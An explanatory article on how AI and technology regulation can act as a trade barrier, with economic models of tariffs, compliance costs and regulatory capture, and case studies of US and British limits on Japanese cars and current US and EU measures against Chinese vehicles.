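# Protectionism and openness in AI regulation

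## How a regulation can work as a trade barrier

Protectionism is government policy that shields domestic producers from foreign competition, whatever its stated aim. Its best-known tool is the tariff, a tax on imports. Much of it now takes the form of regulation, such as product standards, licences, testing requirements and lists of approved goods. When such a rule makes foreign products harder to sell, economists call it a non-tariff barrier. Openness is the opposite policy, which lets foreign firms sell on the same terms as domestic ones.

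This old argument now extends to AI. A small number of firms, most of them American or Chinese, supply the most capable AI models, and businesses in other countries buy or download them. A government that writes rules for AI therefore also affects which suppliers its own businesses can use. Governments rarely describe such rules as protectionist. Theodorakis and Tzeferakou (2025), in *The Rise of Digital Protectionism*, observe that the European Union defends its digital rules chiefly on grounds of fundamental rights, and the United States on grounds of national security and innovation. Those motives may be sincere, but the economic effect of the rules still depends on who bears their cost, which can be worked out with methods that predate AI.

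### Tariffs, quotas and rules

Suppose a country can import a device for $100. At that price its people buy 1,000 devices a year, 300 from domestic makers and 700 from abroad. The government then imposes a 20% tariff, and the price rises to $120. Buyers cut back to 900 devices, domestic makers expand to 500, and imports fall to 400. Buyers lose about $19,000, which is an extra $20 on each of the 900 devices they still buy plus $1,000 for the purchases they give up. Domestic makers gain about $8,000 and the treasury collects another $8,000. Nobody receives the remaining $3,000, which is lost because some devices are now made at home that foreigners make more cheaply, and because some sales no longer happen.

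A quota, or cap on the quantity of imports, would produce the same price if the government set it at 400 devices, but the treasury's $8,000 would go to whoever held the right to import. The American government once gave such rights to oil refiners. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler put the cost of those quotas to the country at $5 billion a year or more. He pointed out that if their real purpose had been national defence, a tariff would have served it more cheaply, because the treasury would have kept the profits.

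Instead of the quota, the country could impose a technical standard that costs foreign makers $20 a device to meet and domestic makers nothing, because their designs already comply. Price and imports would be the same as under the quota, but the $8,000 would pay for testing and redesign. The country would lose $11,000 instead of $3,000, unless the standard has benefits, such as fewer injuries. Economists would say this standard has a tariff equivalent of 20%, meaning that a 20% import tax would reduce imports by the same amount.

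An origin-based restriction, such as a ban on software from a named country, applies to a product because of where it comes from. An origin-neutral rule applies to all firms on paper but may burden some more than others. Theodorakis and Tzeferakou give the example of data localisation, a requirement that companies store personal data inside the country. Domestic cloud providers tend to gain from it, while foreign ones must invest heavily in local operations or leave. Measures like this are also harder to detect than tariffs, and so harder to challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that administers the main global trade agreements.

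UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (May 2026)*, from the United Nations' trade and development agency, reports that non-tariff measures cost exporters more than tariffs do in 88% of countries. The least developed countries lose about 10% of their exports to the G20 economies because their firms cannot meet the requirements. When a government does not notify other countries of a measure, it can cost exporters about as much as a 28% tariff. Many of these rules protect health, safety or the environment, and UNCTAD does not propose scrapping them. It estimates that bringing different countries' rules closer together would cut the costs by 15–30%. The same rule can also serve both public and private interests. VoxEU's *Non-tariff measures and WTO* notes that such measures are often the best available instrument for a public goal, but that politicians can also use them to protect domestic producers.

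### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

A compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule. Part of it grows with sales, as when a manufacturer must fit a safety device to every unit. The fixed part, such as the cost of an annual audit or of having a lawyer read the statute, is the same whatever the firm's size.

A hypothetical rule with a fixed cost of $10 million a year would take up 1% of revenue for a firm with $1 billion in revenue and 50% for a firm with $20 million. If both firms previously kept a fifth of their revenue as profit, the rule would reduce the large firm's profit from $200 million to $190 million and turn the small firm's $4 million profit into a $6 million loss.

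A regulation can reduce the number of foreign products on sale even if it never mentions foreign companies. A large foreign company that earns only $20 million in a country has to decide whether that revenue justifies the cost of complying with the local rule, unless work it has already done for other markets also satisfies the rule. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, and include market withdrawal among the possible outcomes, alongside compliance, partial evasion and no regulation at all.

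Lawmakers often respond to the small firm's problem with an exemption. Suppose the $10 million rule applies only to firms with at least $50 million in revenue. The $20 million firm now pays nothing and has an advantage over its large rival. A firm with $60 million pays about 17% of its revenue. If a firm at $49 million added $2 million in sales, it would take on $10 million in costs, so it has good reason to stop growing.

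Many French labour laws begin to bind when a firm reaches 50 employees: it must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found a bulge of firms just below this threshold and a sharp drop between 49 and 50 workers. From the size of that distortion, it estimated that the rules burden firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. When wages adjust freely in its model, small firms' profits rise by about 7%, because they escape the rules and also pay lower wages, while large firms' profits and total wages both fall by more than 1%. The estimated loss to the whole economy depends heavily on how wages respond. It is 3.4% of GDP if French wages are as rigid as the paper assumes, and 1.3% if they can fall freely.

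American data show the combined effect of fixed costs and exemptions. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, used records from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002–14 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on regulatory tasks. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined such tasks. The share peaked among firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47% greater than among the smallest firms and 18% greater than among the largest. Exemptions appear to explain the smallest firms' lower share, while the largest firms hire specialists and spread the expense.

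So regulation in general does not burden the smallest firms most, at least in the United States. The finding is weaker evidence about new entrants, because the study covers existing firms and does not separately capture the one-time cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, which newcomers face. The study also leaves out the rules' benefits.

### Why a firm might want to be regulated

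A firm has a reason to support a rule that hurts its rivals more than it hurts the firm itself. Stigler built a general theory on this idea. An industry can use the state's unique power of lawful coercion to seek cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, curbs on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Cash subsidies would attract newcomers who share the money. Control over entry, in which he included protective tariffs, avoids this problem. He concluded that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation, which then works mainly to that industry's advantage. This happens because a few producers stand to gain a lot and can organise, while each consumer loses too little to study the matter.

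His best illustration is the weight limits that every American state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. These limits could protect railways from competition as well as protect roads. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, a trade in which trucks threatened them less. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, so the public's interest in protecting its roads played a part too.

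Later writers call this pattern regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it is meant to govern. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the 1971 article never uses the phrase. In a separate essay for ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Coglianese objects to Stigler's words "as a rule". He notes that firms within an industry often want different things from a regulator, and that the theory does not easily explain why the United States abolished so many controls on entry and prices in trucking, airlines and telecommunications in the 1970s and early 1980s. The economist Sam Peltzman, also in ProMarket, writes that industries have often fought new regulation and then, once they lost, played a large part in how agencies ran it. If Peltzman is right,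 a company's opposition to a bill is poor evidence about who will benefit from the finished rule.

A more basic limit of capture theory is that a rule may help established firms and still be worth having because of the harm it prevents. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two of Peltzman's examples. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can afford the trials far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, and their cost led many smaller banks to leave the market. Few people would abolish drug testing because it favors large firms. Capture theory identifies who gains from a rule, but judging the rule also requires an estimate of the poisonings or bank failures avoided.

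Dickinson (2026) contends in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a specific technology tend to entrench established firms, because companies such as Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud. Large firms do have the motive and the means to shape such rules, which gives grounds for suspicion. But whether a particular AI rule does more harm than good depends on the rule.

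Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show when a dominant firm can profit from an action, such as lobbying for a product standard, that raises both its own costs and those of its small competitors. The competitors produce less, and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains if, at its old level of output, the price rises by more than its average cost. For example, if the standard adds $3 a unit to the competitors' costs and $1 to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by $2, the dominant firm earns an extra $1 on every unit. The price rises less if customers can easily do without the product, and in the extreme case the strategy fails. Unlike selling below cost to ruin a competitor, this strategy requires no early losses and works even if the competitors stay in business.

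Consumers usually lose from such a manoeuvre because they pay more. But Salop and Scheffman allow that buyers may be better off, even at the higher price, if the action also increases demand for the product. A safety standard that makes people trust a product more could have that effect.

Raising fixed costs can be an even more effective way to harm rivals, because a firm may profit from the increase while bearing it in full. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, prove this for a wide range of markets. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each firm earns $16 million a year before fixed costs if two firms share a market, $9 million if three do, and $5.8 million if four do. If each firm's fixed costs are $7 million, three firms can survive with a profit of $2 million each, but a fourth would lose money. A new rule then raises each firm's fixed costs to $9 million.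 Three firms would make no profit, so one leaves. The remaining two each make $7 million, which is $5 million more than before the rule, and customers have one fewer supplier.

The result holds if a competitor's exit benefits the remaining firms more when there are fewer of them, as it does in most standard models. It also assumes that the firm that pushed for the rule stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak suggest that domestic firms may have a strong advantage in lobbying, which would make a foreign firm more likely to be the one that leaves.

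### Domestic or foreign, established or new

A tariff or a ban on foreign products favours domestic firms over foreign ones, while a high fixed compliance cost favours large established firms over new ones, wherever they come from. The table shows how each affects four kinds of firm, assuming that the new firms are small and the rule exempts no one.

| | Established firm | New firm |
|---|---|---|
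| Domestic | Gains from an origin-based restriction. Gains on its rivals from a high fixed cost. | Gains from an origin-based restriction. Loses from a high fixed cost. |
| Foreign | Loses from an origin-based restriction. May gain on its rivals from a high fixed cost. | Loses from both. |

People often call a regulation "protectionist" when they mean the right-hand column of the table, but the word properly describes the bottom row. The mistake matters most in a country where large foreign firms already dominate the market. A costly rule that treats foreign and domestic firms alike can strengthen those foreign firms against the domestic start-ups the government hopes to see grow. An exemption for small firms would reverse that result.

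A tariff raises profits at home, but those profits attract new domestic producers, who compete them away. Stigler asked why protected industries do not always seek limits on domestic entry as well. The petroleum industry had obtained both kinds of protection, but most industries had not. He concluded that a tariff gives lasting benefits chiefly where production depends on a scarce domestic resource, such as oil-bearing land.

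### Competitiveness, protection and openness

Politicians defend both protection and openness as good for competitiveness. Here, competitiveness can mean domestic firms' share of the home market, their share of foreign markets, or the productivity of the firms that use the product. Economists call these firms downstream users. An example is a hospital that buys an AI model to draft its records.

A trade barrier can affect AI developers' home sales, their exports, and the organizations that use AI in different ways. If a country banned foreign AI models, its own developers would take the whole home market. Its hospitals, banks and software companies would have to use whatever those developers offered, perhaps at a higher price. Exports might fall because the developers no longer had to match foreign rivals at home, or might eventually rise if a secure home market gave them time to improve.

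That last possibility is the infant-industry argument, the claim that temporary protection lets a young industry learn enough to compete unaided later. Theodorakis and Tzeferakou give the example of a country that wants to make its own microchips. Foreign manufacturers already have the know-how and produce on a scale that keeps their costs low, so a new domestic manufacturer that competed with them directly would probably fail before it had learned enough. Subsidies, tax relief and barriers to foreign chips might keep it in business long enough to catch up.

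Economists traditionally apply two tests, which they name after John Stuart Mill and Charles Francis Bastable. To pass Mill's test, the industry must eventually survive without protection. To pass Bastable's, the later gains must exceed what protection cost, after discounting for the fact that the costs come first. Suppose protection costs the country *C* a year for *T* years and afterwards yields a gain of *G* a year indefinitely, with interest rate *r*. Bastable's test then reduces to a simple condition:

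*G* > *C* × [(1 + *r*)^*T* − 1]

If protection costs $1 billion a year and the interest rate is 5%, five years of protection is worthwhile only if it produces a permanent gain of more than $276 million a year. Ten years of protection must produce more than $629 million a year. Protecting an industry that will be worth $400 million a year to the country is therefore worthwhile only if the industry stops needing protection within about seven years.

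Politics also tends to delay the withdrawal of support. Theodorakis and Tzeferakou warn that a government which withdraws support too early may lose all the progress made, while an industry that has grown used to support is very hard to wean off it. Another objection to protection is that private investors could fund a promising industry through its early losses, as they do for many start-ups. The case for protection is strongest where investors cannot capture the reward, for instance because trained staff take what they have learned to other firms. Even then, a direct subsidy may support the industry at lower cost than a trade barrier, since downstream users can keep buying the cheaper foreign product.

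The basic argument for openness starts from specialisation. A country that imports what others make relatively cheaply can put its own workers and capital into what it does relatively well. Its downstream users get cheaper or better inputs, and its producers must keep up with foreign rivals. The downstream gains from AI could be large because so many industries may use it. *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), a report by the WTO secretariat, simulated two futures up to 2040. With universal adoption of AI and high productivity growth, world trade grew by almost 14 percentage points more than it otherwise would. With uneven adoption and low productivity growth, it grew by just under 7 points more. The scenarios differ in productivity as well as adoption, so the gap does not measure the cost of trade barriers, but it gives an idea of how much may depend on whether AI spreads.

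Openness also has drawbacks, which the example of the $100 device leaves out. The workers and firms that imports displace do not share in the country's overall gains unless somebody compensates them. A country that relies on foreign suppliers for something essential is also vulnerable if those suppliers, or their governments, cut it off.

### The necessity test in trade law

Trade law is meant to separate justified rules from disguised protection. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government's technical regulations must treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones. They must also restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires, taking into account the harm that could follow if the aim were not met. Legitimate aims include safety, environmental protection and national security. The practical question is usually whether a less restrictive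 measure would have worked as well. For example, a country that makes foreign firms repeat a safety test in a local laboratory would have trouble defending the requirement if accepting a competent foreign laboratory's results would catch the same faults.

This agreement covers goods, such as a car with AI in it. A business that sends queries to a model on a server abroad seems to be buying a service, and services fall under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under GATS, a country must treat foreign suppliers equally only in the sectors it has chosen to list, and the necessity tests are narrower. WTO members have been discussing how to classify digital products for 25 years without settling the matter, according to *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence*, by the Canadian research institute IISD. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article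 in the Journal of World Trade, argues that treating generative AI as a good is untenable and that the services rules should apply. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act may conflict with both treaties.

Another difficulty, besides classification, is that the drafters of the goods agreement had static, tangible products in mind, as 고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, points out in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*. A certificate for a lift or a toaster describes the machine that the customer will go on using, but an AI developer can change the model behind a product after the regulator has tested it. The regulator must then decide whether to test it again, and each new test adds to the supplier's costs.

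## American limits on Japanese and Chinese cars

The United States has twice in the past half-century restricted cars from an Asian country that could make them more cheaply than American carmakers. In 1981 it persuaded Japan to cap its car exports, but did not limit how many cars Japanese firms could build in American factories. Since 2024 it has kept out Chinese electric cars with a 100% tariff and a ban on Chinese software, and the ban also covers any cars that Chinese companies might build in the United States. Economists have had decades to measure the effects of the Japanese export cap, but the exclusion of Chinese cars is too recent for that. In December 2026 members of Congress were preparing to extend the exclusion.

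### Why Detroit asked for protection in 1980

Before the mid-1970s, American carmakers cared more about escaping safety and pollution rules than about imports. That changed with the oil crisis of 1979, when fuel prices jumped, buyers turned to the small cars that Japanese firms made well, and a recession cut sales of all kinds of cars. By the end of the year, imports held 22% of the market and more than 200,000 people in the industry were out of work, according to Nelson's *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection* (1996). Chrysler avoided bankruptcy only with $1.5 billion in federal loan guarantees.

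In mid-1980 Ford and the United Auto Workers asked the International Trade Commission for relief. The commission, a federal agency, can recommend temporary limits on imports only if imports are a "substantial cause" of an industry's trouble, meaning that no other cause matters more. In November it rejected the petitions by three votes to two. The majority found that the recession had done more harm than imports, and that the shift in demand towards smaller cars had done at least as much. Costs were another problem. Between 1967 and 1980 pay in American car plants more than tripled, rising faster than in the rest of manufacturing, while output per worker grew only about as fast as elsewhere. Limiting Japanese cars could therefore address only some of the industry's problems.

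The carmakers disagreed about import limits. General Motors (GM) refused to support the petition, partly because it planned to import small cars from Japan and sell them under its own name. It later lobbied for a higher limit so it could import more Isuzus and Suzukis, while Chrysler lobbied to keep the limit unchanged.

After the commission's decision, the industry's allies turned to Congress. In February 1981 two senators introduced a bill to hold Japanese imports at their 1978–79 average for three years. President Reagan, a free trader, had just taken office, and at least one of his senior aides feared that vetoing such a bill would lose him the goodwill he needed for tax reform. A voluntary export restraint, under which the exporting country limits its own sales, could spare him from having to sign or veto the bill. The Japanese government was willing and repeatedly asked what level would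 be acceptable. American officials replied that they were committed to free trade but that a limit would probably be a good thing.

In the spring Japan announced a limit of 1.68 million cars a year, 7.7% fewer than it had been shipping. It kept that figure for three years and raised it to 1.85 million for the fourth. In 1985 the Reagan administration stopped asking for a limit, but Japan kept one, at 2.3 million cars, into the early 1990s.

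### Quota rent

Japan had a financial reason to continue the restraint. A limit on imports raises the price, and the extra money, called quota rent, goes to whoever holds the quota rights. American refiners held the rights under the oil quotas, so the rent stayed in the United States. Under the car restraint, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) divided the right to export among Japanese manufacturers, so they collected the rent. In the example of the $100 device, losing the rent to foreign exporters would raise the importing country's loss from $3,000 to $11,000. Nelson cites a 1986 estimate that the restraint transferred about $2 billion to Japanese producers. MITI based each firm's allocation loosely on its existing market share, which favoured Japan's established exporters over its newer ones.

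Krishna shows in *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* that, in markets with only a few sellers, a limit on quantity can increase the profits of both domestic and foreign firms. Normally, an American carmaker that raises its prices loses customers to Japanese rivals. If those rivals have already reached their limit, they cannot serve the extra customers, so the American firm can raise its prices at less risk. The Japanese firms can then charge more too. This result holds only if the limit is not too severe. It also implies that domestic output may fall, because the protected firms may prefer to sell fewer cars at a higher profit on each.

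A quota on the number of cars also changes which cars a firm ships. Suppose a manufacturer earns $300 on a basic model and $900 on a well-equipped one. Without a limit, it ships both because each adds to its profit. If it can send only 100,000 cars a year, each basic car shipped in place of a well-equipped one reduces its profit by $600. The firm will therefore shift towards expensive models as long as it can find buyers for them.

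City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reports that the average price of a Japanese car sold in the United States rose 25% between 1980 and 1986, from $6,585 to $8,229. The average price of a domestic car rose 19%, from $7,758 to $9,223. These averages rise when a given car costs more, but also when firms sell better-equipped cars. They also don't separate the effect of the restraint from the effects of everything else that happened in those six years.

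### Estimating the cost to buyers

In *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (1995, final version 1999), Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes modeled the whole American car market to isolate the effect of the restraint. They wanted to test a theory that was new when the restraint began. It held that in an industry where a few large firms earn high profits, a government might make its country richer by shifting some of the profits from foreign firms to domestic ones.

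Their data cover the models on sale from 1971 to 1990, with 2,217 observations in all. In the model, each buyer chooses the car with the highest value of *u*, or buys no new car at all:

*u* = *b* × *x* − *a* × *p* + *q* + *e*

Here *x* stands for the car's features, which are its size, its power relative to its weight, whether it has air conditioning, and how far it goes on a dollar of fuel. The price is *p*, *q* is any quality that buyers can see but the data leave out, and *e* is the buyer's personal liking for that car. The weights *b* differ from buyer to buyer, and price matters less to people with higher incomes.

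The model must allow for differences in taste to estimate which American cars gain when Japanese ones become more expensive. If everyone weighed a car's features the same way, Honda Civic buyers would respond to a price rise by switching to Cadillacs and small Fords in proportion to how well each was already selling. With varied tastes, someone who chose a Civic for its fuel economy will probably move to another small car.

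On the other side of the market, each manufacturer sets the prices that maximise its profit. For a firm with a single model, this gives:

*p* = *c* + *m* + *t*

The cost of supplying one more car is *c*, and *m* is the markup that demand allows. The last term, *t*, applies only to cars that counted towards the Japanese limit. It is an implicit tax, equal to the tax per car that would have produced the same prices as the restraint. The researchers estimated *c* from a car's features, wages and exchange rates, and *m* from demand. For each year, they attributed to *t* any difference in price between Japanese imports and other cars that *c* and *m* did not explain.

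Rysman (2009), a set of lecture slides in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*, reproduces the results. The limits below are higher than the official figures for cars because they include utility vehicles and shipments to Puerto Rico.

| Year | Limit (millions) | Imports (millions) | Implicit tax per car | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.83 | 1.83 | −$85 | $187 |
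| 1982 | 1.83 | 1.83 | −$22 | $228 |
| 1983 | 1.83 | 1.85 | $1 | $248 |
| 1984 | 2.02 | 2.03 | $403 | $245 |
| 1985 | 2.51 | 2.61 | $361 | $303 |
| 1986 | 2.51 | 2.52 | $675 | $307 |
| 1987 | 2.51 | 2.38 | $1,558 | $353 |
| 1988 | 2.51 | 2.12 | $1,490 | $379 |
| 1989 | 2.51 | 2.02 | $1,277 | $458 |
| 1990 | 2.51 | 1.91 | $1,063 | $469 |

The limit's estimated effect on prices is close to zero until 1984, even though Japanese firms filled their quota from the first year. Demand was weak in 1981, when banks' benchmark lending rate was almost 19%. Berry and colleagues suggest that firms may have shipped their full allocation anyway because shipping less risked a smaller allocation later, and they could store unsold cars until demand recovered. Nelson also concludes that the limit did not constrain firms in its first two years, though he dates the jump in prices to 1983. However, many buyers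 reportedly struggled to find basic Japanese models soon after the limit began, so it may already have changed what firms shipped.

In 1987–90 the puzzle is reversed. Imports were well below the limit, by almost 600,000 vehicles in 1990, yet the implicit tax was at its highest. One possible explanation is the yen, which rose steeply against the dollar from 1985 to 1988 and made Japanese cars more expensive to sell in America. In the model's estimates, exchange rates hardly affected costs, which surprised its builders and conflicts with other research. If the model understates the effect of the yen, it probably overstates the effect of the restraint in these years.

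Over the whole period, the restraint cost American buyers an estimated $13 billion and raised American carmakers' profits by $10 billion, for a net loss of $3 billion. The standard error of the net loss is $7.5 billion, so the study does not rule out the small national gain that the theory of profit-shifting would predict. Its evidence that buyers paid for the carmakers' profits is much firmer than its evidence on the net effect.

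Whether the export restraint caused a net loss or a net gain, a tariff would have been better for the United States, because the government would have collected the money that Japanese manufacturers kept. Multiplying each year's implicit tax by that year's imports suggests that an equivalent tariff would have raised more than $10 billion, enough to turn the estimated $3 billion loss into a gain.

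De Melo and Tarr, in *VERs under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, simulated the American car market under various assumptions about competition and investment. In their preferred version, the export restraint cost more than $200,000 for each car job it protected, several times what a car worker earned. Paying displaced workers directly would have cost far less, but it would not have preserved their jobs.

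### Japanese factories in America

The restraint counted only imported cars, so Japanese firms could sell more by building cars in the United States. American Compass, a think tank that favours industrial policy, bases its defence of the restraint largely on this exemption. Japanese companies had no car assembly plants in the country in 1980, but within a decade Toyota, Honda, Nissan, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Isuzu and Subaru were assembling cars there. American Compass counts eight new assembly plants with 26,600 jobs in the South and Midwest, about 100,000 further jobs as firms also moved production of parts and materials, and more than $25 billion of foreign investment in 2022 dollars. It estimates that prices were 8% higher on average in 1981–84, which cost consumers $5.1 billion.

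American Compass also argues that American carmakers used the time well. By 1989 they needed 25% less labour to produce a car than in 1979, which implies that productivity grew by about 3% a year, roughly twice the rate of the 1970s. This resembles the infant-industry argument, but applied to an old industry that had fallen behind. Japan had sheltered and subsidised its carmakers for decades before they became the most efficient in the world.

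City Journal replies that foreign firms were coming to America anyway, though it concedes that the export limits brought Japanese factories sooner. Volkswagen, which faced no export limit, bought a plant in Pennsylvania in 1976 and was producing 800 cars a day there by 1978. City Journal also stresses that the limits hurt poorer buyers most, including people who later bought used cars, because Japanese cars had been the cheaper ones. It cites a 2015 study by Nicola Lacetera and Justin Sydnor, which found that Toyotas built in America did not match the quality of Japanese-built ones until 2002. It doubts that the big American carmakers learned much, since they returned to less fuel-efficient cars when oil was cheap in the 1990s and sought government help again in 2008.

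Japanese firms were under other pressure to build in America besides the restraint. The UAW had urged them to build there since the mid-1970s, and in late 1981 its allies introduced a bill that would have required any company selling more than 500,000 cars a year to make 90% of their content locally. The bill passed the House of Representatives by 215 votes to 188 and died in the Senate, but Nelson regards it as a clear signal. The expensive yen later gave Japanese firms another reason to produce in America, where their costs would be in dollars. American Compass credits the restraint with all the investment that followed, which must overstate its effect.

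American Compass also defends the cost to consumers by noting that the restraint prompted nearly three times as much foreign investment, but that comparison is misleading because the factories belong to Japanese shareholders, who receive the profits. The country gains the difference between what the new jobs pay and what those workers would otherwise have earned, plus anything that local suppliers and rivals learn. Some of the jobs also replaced jobs in Michigan, because a Honda built in Ohio could take a sale from a Chevrolet as easily as one built in Japan could.

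The timing of the limit's effects weakens both sides' arguments. If the limit had almost no effect on prices before 1984, as Berry and colleagues estimate, it cost consumers less in those years than American Compass believes. But it also protected Detroit less, and the carmakers' early recovery owed more to the end of the recession. Japanese firms that planned American plants at the time would have been responding mainly to the fear of tighter limits.

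### The British restraint

Britain limited Japanese cars for even longer, from 1977 to 1999, and its experience shows more clearly that protecting a country's factories is different from protecting its firms. Walker (2015) found in *Strategic Trade Policy, Competition and Welfare* that the restraint on Japanese exports failed to help the British-owned car industry. It mainly benefited American multinationals with British factories and the Japanese manufacturers, at a substantial cost to British consumers. Walker concludes, with some caveats, that the policy left the country worse off on balance.

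An American company with a plant in Britain counted as a domestic producer under the restraint, so it could take the sales that Japanese firms were not allowed to make. If it was more efficient than its British-owned competitors, it was better placed to win those sales. A trade barrier protects any company that produces inside it, so a government that wants to build up national companies may mostly help foreign ones.

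### Tariffs and software rules for Chinese cars

In 2024 the Biden administration raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. A car worth $20,000 at the port now costs its importer $40,000. A tariff this high raises less revenue than a moderate one would because hardly anybody pays it. Since the tariff depends on where a car is made, a Chinese company could avoid it by building cars in the United States, as Japanese firms did in the 1980s.

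In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule on connected vehicles, which are cars that exchange data with outside networks, and the Trump administration has kept it. The rule bans most software that firms develop or maintain in China, and it covers companies with significant Chinese ownership. According to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report, the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware restrictions with model year 2030. Affected companies can apply for authorisation to sell a particular product, but the department does not publish the applications or its decisions.

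American firms have needed these authorisations too. Ford builds its Lincoln Nautilus in China and installs the car's software there, though it develops the software in the United States. In June 2026 it was seeking permission to keep importing the car. GM, which makes the Buick Envision in China, plans to move production to Kansas in 2028. Volvo Cars, whose majority owner is the Chinese company Geely, received an authorisation in May 2026 but must still meet the rule's technical terms. The Italian tyre-maker Pirelli warned that the rule might bar one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government then limited how many directors that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli announced it would make the product in America.

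Parts suppliers face a subtler problem, because teams in several countries often work on a single piece of software. While the rule was a draft, their trade association asked whether it would apply "to a single line of code". A supplier has to trace the origin of its code and components however many units it sells. Much of the cost is fixed, so a rule aimed at Chinese firms can also favour large suppliers over small ones. GM has already told some of its suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027.

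### The bill before Congress

The Connected Vehicle Security Act would write the exclusion into law, so a later administration could not simply repeal it. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026). The draft went further than the existing rule by barring cars from any company in which Chinese entities held more than 15%. This moved the restriction from the source of a car's technology to the nationality of its maker's shareholders. Yu (2026) pointed out in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* that this change could affect carmakers based outside China.

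Mercedes-Benz complicated the bill because Chinese investors own almost 20% of the company, though their stake is passive. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, warned that the bill needed substantial changes. *Senate punts bill to permanently ban Chinese cars until after midterm elections* (Cappelletti and Tang, 2026) reports that one senator, Rand Paul, held up the bill in September over its treatment of Mercedes. By late November the negotiators had agreed on changes to protect the company, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Political Wire's *Chinese Automakers Face Possible U.S. Ban* (2026).

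In early December the bill's leading supporters in the House and Senate announced a joint text. It would ban the import, production, sale and resale of vehicles and connected technology with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea (Vimal, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*, 2026). The first prohibitions would take effect on 1 January 2027. Supporters include the UAW, the Teamsters, the parts suppliers' association and several carmakers (IANS, *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs*, 2026). As of 4 December neither chamber had passed the bill (IANS, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026).

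Sponsors of the ban on Chinese vehicles defend it on two grounds. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative John Moolenaar cites both the need to protect American manufacturing from predatory trade practices and the danger of cars that collect data for a hostile power. These grounds call for different remedies. A tariff or a subsidy could offset unfairly low prices but would not prevent spying, and the case for a security rule does not depend on a car's price.

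The security concern is serious because modern cars record where people go and what surrounds them, and their makers can change the software remotely. An attacker with access could interfere with one car's steering or brakes, or disable thousands of cars at once and block a city's roads. American proposals to restrict Chinese AI models rest partly on a similar worry about software from a rival power.

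It is less clear that a total ban is necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compete, Don't Retreat*, by the policy scholar David Hart, proposes that Chinese carmakers store American drivers' data in the United States, just as China requires Tesla to store Chinese drivers' data in China. It also proposes that officials either test the cars' software rigorously or have trusted suppliers write it. Storing data locally would restrict trade less than a ban, but it would not prevent sabotage. Testing may not prevent it either, because a manufacturer can alter the software after the test, a problem the South Korean trade official raised about AI products. Having a trusted firm write and update the code would solve that problem if the Chinese manufacturer had no other way to access the car's systems.

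### Europe's duties

The European Union has chosen to make Chinese electric cars more expensive rather than exclude them. In October 2024 it imposed duties of up to 35%, varying by company. EU law also allows an exporter to offer a minimum price instead of paying the duty. Under such a deal the customer still pays more, but the exporter keeps the extra money, much as Japanese firms did under the export restraint.

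Chinese companies can also avoid the duties by building in Europe, and some have begun to. The battery maker CATL, for example, is using money from its 2025 share offering to build a factory in Hungary. The Council on Foreign Relations sees a repeat of the 1980s, when import limits drew in foreign factories. It cites a forecast by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that the world's car markets will split into three groups. North America, Japan and South Korea would shut out both Chinese cars and Chinese factories. The EU, Brazil and Thailand would accept the factories but few of the cars. Countries without a car industry, such as Australia, would import freely.

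### Would protection make American carmakers more competitive?

Supporters of the American barriers argue that open competition would be unfair. Chinese carmakers have received more than $230 billion in government support since 2009, by one conservative estimate, and some can keep selling at a loss. If they drove American firms out of business, the plants, suppliers and skills would be hard to rebuild. The industry directly employs nearly 775,000 Americans, and armed forces need some of the same batteries, motors and rare-earth metals as electric cars. Supporters say tariffs give American carmakers time and keep the country from depending on a rival power for its transport.

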